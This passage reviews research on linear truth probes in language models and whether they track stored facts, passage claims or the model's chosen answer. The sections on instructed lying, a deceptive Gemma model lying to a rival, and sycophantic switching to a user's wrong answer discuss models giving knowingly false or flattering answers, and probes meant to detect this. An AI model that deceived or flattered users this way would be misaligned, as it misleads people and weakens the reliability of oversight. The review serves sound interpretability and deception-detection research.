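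Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, use a conflict probe to help models follow retrieved documents. Their system, ProbeRAG, breaks a document into short statements and flags those that contradict the model's memory. They trained the probe on MQuAKE, a dataset for editing facts in language models, using the original facts as agreeing statements and the edited versions as conflicting ones. The probe was 96.5% to 98.4% accurate on new MQuAKE statements and 79.6% to 88.8% accurate on three sets of questions with documents.

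The method appears to run each statement through the model by itself. If so, there is no passage for memory to conflict with, and "London is the capital of France" counts as a conflict only because the model has stored Paris. When the model's memory is correct, the conflict label is then the truth label reversed. A linear version of this probe would probably point almost directly away from a truth direction fitted on bare facts, but this wouldn't show how the model handles passages. The ProbeRAG probe is a small neural network with several layers, so it has no single direction to compare.

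Yen's conflict probe was trained on 852 examples that did include passages, built with the name substitutions of Longpre and colleagues. It used the last token of each prompt and separated altered passages from originals with about 88% accuracy at its best layers. But substitution leaves details of the original answer in the passage, so the new name can fit poorly with the rest. A probe could detect that mismatch without detecting a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

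The comparison with random directions already cast doubt on this probe's AUROC of 0.98 on the biographies with altered years. Yen gives another reason for caution. Probes fitted directly on the claims from those biographies scored at least 0.96 at every layer, but they did as well on a contrast that separated only two versions of the text. Near-perfect separation was therefore easy to get on these claims, whatever the label meant.

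Yen also applied the probe to claims that either restated the source or added a detail from memory without contradicting it. Its best AUROC was 0.70, which suggests that the simplest alternative explanation, that the probe separates recalling from copying, doesn't fully account for the 0.98. However, the two sets of claims also differed in content.

### Comparing the directions

Once the researcher has linear probes for truth and for the rival readings, the easiest comparison is the angle between their directions. For directions θ and v, its cosine is

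cos = θ·v / (‖θ‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two directions point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce.

A small angle between two probe directions means that pushing the activations along one will also raise the score along the other, but it doesn't show that the probes measure the same property. If the probes were fitted to aliased labels, the angle could be small, or exactly zero, because the fitting data didn't distinguish the properties. For example, the ally-fitted probes for the true bit and the prescribed answer have a cosine of 1 by construction.

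Two directions can rank statements differently even when the angle between them is small. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are about 11 degrees apart. Suppose the first entry of the activations has a standard deviation of 1 across statements, the second has a standard deviation of 20, and the two are independent. The scores along the two directions then have a correlation of −0.6, because the second entry varies enough to dominate both scores, and its weight has opposite signs in the two directions. Some entries in real residual streams are also much larger than others, so this could happen in practice.

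Jayabahu's probes show something similar. At the final layer of the reliably deceptive Gemma model, the ally-fitted direction and the direction fitted on both contexts were partly aligned, with a cosine of 0.53. Yet in rival conversations the ally-fitted direction ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards, while the direction fitted on both contexts ranked it perfectly.

A large angle between two directions doesn't prove that they're independent either. In the invented example with m and u, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their scores on bare facts are always equal. The bare-fact direction (1, 1) is 45 degrees from both, so we can conclude from the angles only that it could be related to either. The margin shift distinguishes the two directions, since it is 0 along (1, 0) and 2 along (0, 1).

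The angle between two directions doesn't reliably predict how much their steering effects will differ. In an instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu found that the ally-fitted direction and the one fitted on both contexts had similar effects at layers 8 and 16, where their cosine was above 0.98. At layers 24 and 32 the cosine was lower, and the ally-fitted direction changed the answers much more than the other did. But at layer 40, where the cosine was lowest, neither had much effect.

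The researcher should therefore freeze each probe, then test all the directions on the same switched runs. For each item, the researcher can compare the margin shift along the truth direction with the shift along the direction for the model's answer. If both shifts are large on the same items and the shift along the conflict direction is small, that supports the reading that truth scores follow the source the model is using. Fitting each probe twice, on separate halves of the data, gives a baseline for the angles between directions, since even two fits to the same label will differ when there are few examples and thousands of dimensions.

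## What experiments show about truth directions and context

No published experiment appears to have read a truth probe while switching a model between memory and passage, although a very recent one would be easy to miss. Minder and colleagues made the switch by changing a setting inside the model, but they didn't read a truth probe in the two runs. Most studies of truth directions read a probe before and after changing the text, but they don't control whether the model follows its memory or the passage.

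These studies can't isolate the source the model is using, but they can provide evidence against other interpretations. New text might strengthen or weaken a model's recall, so the truth margin could grow or shrink even if the direction tracked only stored facts. But weaker recall could only shrink the margin towards zero, so a clearly negative margin would need another explanation.

### Premises before a statement

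Schouten and colleagues took school science questions from a dataset called EntailmentBank. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt then gives premises, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and labels each one correct or incorrect. It ends by labelling one of the two answers correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the activations at that label. The score for an answer combines the readings for the two possible endings:

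p = ½ [1 + p("correct") − p("incorrect")]

The table gives average scores in Llama-2-7B for two logistic regression probes, one trained on prompts without premises and the other on prompts whose premises are all labeled "correct".

| Label on the premises | Supported answer, probe fitted without premises | Contradicted answer, same probe | Supported answer, probe fitted with premises | Contradicted answer, same probe |
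|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With no premises in the prompt, both probes averaged 0.50 across supported and contradicted answers together. The supported answers are also the true ones, so the probes may already have scored the two kinds somewhat differently from the model's memory alone. The premises therefore may not account for the full difference between 0.50 and the scores with premises, which were 0.78 for supported answers and 0.24 for contradicted ones.

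Comparing the two rows is safer because changing the label on the premises leaves the question, the answer and nearly all the wording the same. For the first probe, this change cuts the gap between the answers from 0.54 to 0.18, so the direction seems to respond to both stored facts and the text's claims. If it tracked only stored facts, the whole gap should have remained, and if it tracked only the text's claims, the gap should probably have disappeared, because the text now labels the supporting premises as wrong.

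Recall might explain part of this, since a true premise about hemispheres could help the model remember that the answer is December. A second dataset, SNLI, makes that explanation less likely because its premises describe pictures the model has never seen and has no stored facts about. For example, a premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the statement to judge that the children are wet. A logistic regression probe fitted without premises still gave supported statements an average of 0.67 and contradicted ones 0.31. Some of that gap comes from a known flaw in SNLI: the statement alone often gives away the right label. One type of probe reached 63% accuracy on SNLI while showing no sensitivity to the premises.

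The SNLI results also reveal a weakness in the two opposed error scores that Schouten and colleagues use to distinguish trust in the text from trust in the model's own assessment. Both scores are multiples of the premise effect, which is how far a premise labelled "correct" moves the statement's score:

effect = p(labelled "correct") − p(no premise)

error if the model trusts the text = max{[p(labelled "incorrect") − p(no premise)] / effect, 0}

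error if the model trusts itself = |[p(labelled "incorrect") − p(labelled "correct")] / effect|

Suppose a statement scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after a premise labelled "correct" and 0.6 after the same premise labelled "incorrect". The last score differs from the first by 0.1 and from the second by 0.2. Dividing each difference by 0.3, the gap between the first two scores, gives errors of 0.33 and 0.67, so the probe is closer to what we'd expect from a model that trusts the text. The EntailmentBank probe fitted without premises was also closer to this, with average errors of 0.21 and 1.36.

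On SNLI, the probe fitted with premises had errors of 0.79 and 0.28. The direction probably responded to what the premise described and changed little with the word "incorrect". The errors suggest that the model relied on its own assessment of the premise, but it can't have had one because it never saw the picture. A low second error can therefore mean that the probe is insensitive to the label, even if the model has no assessment of its own.

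Irrelevant premises also had a large effect. With the EntailmentBank probe fitted without premises, a premise of random characters changed a statement's score 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. For the probe fitted with premises, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios ignore whether the score rose or fell, so large changes on single items could still cancel out over many items.

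Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama-2-7B where the truth direction reflected the model's memory before the text had any influence. In every layer where a probe classified statements better than chance, it was also sensitive to the premises. In a comparison of OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model's late layers depended more on the label. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

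These results are evidence that the truth direction doesn't track only stored facts. They don't show whether it tracks the passage's claim or the model's answer, because the model's preference for "correct" over "incorrect" moved in the same direction as the probe scores. On EntailmentBank, that preference averaged 0.61 for supported answers and 0.38 for contradicted ones when the premises were labeled "correct".

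### Bare-fact probes applied to passages

The protocol for the France item requires a probe fitted on bare facts to work on statements that follow a passage. Bao and colleagues provide some evidence that such a probe can. They fitted probes on single statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B in three tasks: science questions with a supporting text (SciQ), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and summaries of news articles (XSum). They report that the probes carried over to the questions and the summaries, and that accuracy generally improved when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples.

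Bao and colleagues point out that an answer that follows a false passage is correct according to the passage but factually wrong. However, they don't describe any passages written to contradict the model's memory. On SciQ and BoolQ, the stored fact, the passage's claim and the right answer would normally agree, so a probe should be accurate whichever of the three it reads.

The summaries are more informative, because a model is less likely to have memorised the details of a news article. If it hadn't memorised them, a direction that tracked only stored facts would have carried little information about whether a summary was true. But the true and false summaries came from different datasets, so the probes could have picked up a difference in style.

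Even where these probes transfer, they make many mistakes. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question in a set of trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were right, compared with 64% of those that a probe accepted as true.

Adarsh and colleagues found that a passage that contradicts a model's memory turns the vector between true and false completions, so a bare-fact probe might still lose accuracy when the two disagree. They instructed a model to support a statement in one run and refute it in another, both with and without a passage. They then subtracted the activations for the false completion from those for the true one to get the vector, v. As a baseline, they used five kinds of irrelevant text in place of the passage, from random characters to passages about other statements. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted memory turned v 13 to 22 degrees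 further than irrelevant text did. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the difference was 12 to 17 degrees. Passages that agreed with memory turned v at most about 2 degrees further than irrelevant text did in Llama, and often turned it less than irrelevant text did. In Mistral, they turned it at most 5 degrees further. The effect of contradiction was weaker in two smaller models, and in one of them it disappeared when the irrelevant text was ordinary prose.

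A turn of this kind reduces a frozen probe's margin without necessarily reversing it. If the probe's direction is v without the passage, scaled to length 1, then

margin with the passage = ‖v with the passage‖ × cos(angle)

A passage that makes v 10% longer and rotates it by 60 degrees reduces the margin to 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times its old value. The margin becomes negative only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

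It isn't clear that v represents truth, though. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would change the sign of both vectors and leave the angle between them the same, so the angle doesn't depend on the truth labels. It measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, and that difference may consist largely of the choice the model was told to make. But Adarsh and colleagues also fitted ordinary truth probes to these activations and got reasonable accuracy, so the activations do contain some truth signal.

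The experiment does not rule out any interpretation of the truth direction. The instruction determined whether the model supported or refuted the statement, and Adarsh and colleagues kept only statements for which the model followed all four prompts, so the passage could not change the answer. They describe their analysis as correlational and leave interventions to future work.

### Conversations that reverse the margin

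The clearest reversals come from conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression probe to Gemma 3 27B's activations on yes-no questions. They appended each answer to the question, read the activations at "Yes" or "No", and defined the margin as the true answer's score minus the false answer's score.

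They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After that, they gave it two example questions with wrong answers. The margin on new questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted on questions about ethics reversed in the same way.

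The prompt makes no claim about sound or space, so a direction that tracked the text's claims would have had nothing to track. The stored facts were the same as before, but the answer the model would give changed. This result is therefore the best evidence so far that an ordinary truth direction can track the model's answer. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe behaved similarly when the model lied to a rival.

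Another possible explanation for the reversal is that the direction tracks whether what an answer conveys matches the stored fact. On opposite day, "No" means yes, so such a direction would also reverse. Full statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" might be less open to this explanation than a bare "Yes" or "No", but an instruction to speak in opposites could change what they convey too.

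Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first direction followed the expected behaviour, so they fitted a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling every prompt by the true answer. This trains the direction not to depend on the opposite-day instruction. They then used scripted conversations in which the model claims to be conscious, or describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma hadn't written these scripts but processed them as if they were its own earlier replies.

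The new direction reversed anyway, but only on questions about the topic of the conversation. Its margin on general facts stayed roughly the same. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
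| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

So the margin broadly followed the answers again. This counts against the idea that the direction tracks only stored facts, because the conversation didn't change the model's weights and weaker recall can't explain a negative margin. The consciousness questions are weak evidence for this because their true answers are disputed, but the chakra questions are less ambiguous.

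The conversations changed both the claims in the text and the model's answers, so it is hard to tell which of the two the direction tracks. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth with the side the model was taking, even though both sides' earlier arguments were still in the prompt. A direction that added up the text's claims wouldn't swing this way, but one that gave most weight to the latest claim could.

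Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model gaining consciousness. This is evidence against the direction tracking whatever the text contains, but it could still track what the text presents as true. The accuracy figures cover only the conversations, so we can't tell whether the stories also changed the model's answers.

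In one case, the margin changed without a matching change in the answers. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on questions about chakras partly recovered but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. If the direction tracked only the model's answers, that margin should not have shrunk. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the exchange may have made the model less confident.

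False statements in the prompt don't reverse a truth probe by themselves. Bao and colleagues put five answered exam questions before a new one and made the last three answers wrong. Their probes classified the new answer almost as accurately as when all five examples were right. Llama-3.1-8B wasn't told to continue the errors, which may be why the result differs from the opposite-day result. The models also differ, and their size could matter. Lampinen and colleagues found clear reversals after the conversations in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but little change in the 4-billion-parameter one, so probes that look stable in small models may reverse in larger ones.

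### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked two models to judge statements "True" or "False", either honestly or as a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly. Under the dishonest instruction, accuracy on affirmative statements dropped from 97.1% to 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 97.9% to 15.9% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Under both instructions, linear probes on the middle layers predicted the instructed answer with high accuracy, which might suggest that the models still represent the truth when told to answer incorrectly.

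Long and colleagues argue that a single boundary between "True" and "False" works under every instruction. They infer that the factual signal survives and that the lie arises in later layers. However, they describe training a separate probe for each instruction, which undermines this inference. Under the dishonest instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing a probe for one gives an equally accurate probe for the other. Separate probes would do equally well whether the direction had stayed the same or reversed, so the result rules out none of the readings. Training a probe under the honest instruction and applying it unchanged under the dishonest one would show whether the direction had reversed.

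Long and colleagues also compared the average activations of sparse-autoencoder features. The honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while the dishonest instruction changed them sharply in Llama's middle layers, around layers 10 to 16. Part of that change may come from words such as "dishonest" in the prompt.

### Answers that agree with the user

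A user's wrong answer plays much the same role in a prompt as a passage that names London. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a dataset from such cases. They first asked a model science and maths questions without context to find its original answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who believes a particular answer. They paired each case where the model switched to the user's answer with a case where it kept its original answer. Both prompts in a pair have the same question and biography, but differ in the answer the user prefers.

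A truth direction that tracked the stored fact should score replies that kept the original answer above those that dropped it. One that tracked the model's answer should score both kinds alike, because each reply gives the model's answer in that run. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements of five types, such as definitions and empirical facts. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, these probes worked well across almost all the types, but their AUROC on the replies to users was about 0.55, close to chance.

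This is evidence against the stored-fact reading, though a probe can also score near chance because it doesn't work on this kind of text at all. The model may also have changed its answers mostly on questions where its memory was weak. The information was still present, since a probe fitted on all the datasets did well on each one.

Truth probes seem to work less well on the replies to users after a model has been trained as an assistant. Probes fitted on four types of statement reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these replies for the base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 for the assistant versions. A truth direction may therefore depend less on the stored fact after this training, and a margin shift measured in a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

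In another dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for dishonest ones. With these labels, a direction that followed literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the request should be near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so neither description fits.

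The paper also offers a better way to compare two probes than the ordinary angle between them. The Mahalanobis cosine takes into account how much the activations vary along each direction. For directions w and v,

cos = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. For the two directions 11 degrees apart in the earlier example, it is −0.6, while the ordinary cosine is 0.98.

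Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds because each dataset's own probe separated its true and false examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlated strongly with that probe's scores was bound to do well. The measure would still be useful in the switch test for comparing the truth direction with a direction for the model's answer on the switched runs.

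### Moving the truth direction

The experiments described so far only read a truth direction. Researchers have also pushed activations along one to test whether the model uses it. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements in the prompt and made LLaMA-2 models more inclined to label them "TRUE". This shows that the direction affects how a model judges a statement it is reading, but it may not affect which answer the model recalls.

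Ying and colleagues tested recall using both general and dataset-specific truth directions. To find the general directions, they fitted a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, repeating this several times. After removing the general directions, they fitted probes on single datasets to find directions that worked only there.

They then added a fixed multiple of one direction at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how the push changed

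log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. Both effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. The specific directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but did not make the correct one more likely.

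Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. Another possible explanation is that fitting on the replies to users mixed something unhelpful into the general direction, since the direction specific to those replies lowered the gap even more. In either case, a direction can track truth across many subjects and still do little to help the model answer correctly. This is consistent with all the interpretations of the direction, because a probe can track a stored fact or a chosen answer through activations that have little influence on the output.

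The effect of a push can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". Without a conversation, pushing along this direction made the model say "Yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "No" more often. On questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect with and without the conversation. The researchers warn that this direction comes from a different token than the directions they read earlier, so the result doesn't show what those earlier directions do.

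The intervention by Schouten and colleagues comes closest to the full test, because they changed activations while keeping the text fixed and then read a truth probe. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they took premises labelled "correct" and shifted the activations at the label and the following full stop towards false, by the distance between the average true and average false activations. Probe scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for statements that the premises supported, and rose for statements that they contradicted. The direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others.

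The researchers used the same direction to edit the premise's representation and to score the later statement. This would be a problem if they had done both at the same token, but the statement comes after the premise, so its score could change only if later computation carried the effect forward. The result therefore counts against the idea that the direction merely reflects stored facts without affecting later statements. It can't show whether the direction tracks what the passage claims or which source the model is using, because the researchers changed whether a premise appeared true, not which source the model answered from.

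A researcher could make a similar edit to the France item, pushing the passage's sentence about London towards false, and check whether the model then answers Paris. If it did, the truth direction would help determine whether the model answers from memory or from the passage, and the switch that Minder and colleagues found might work partly by marking the passage as false. Schouten and colleagues measured probe scores, not the model's answers, so their experiment does not show whether this happens.
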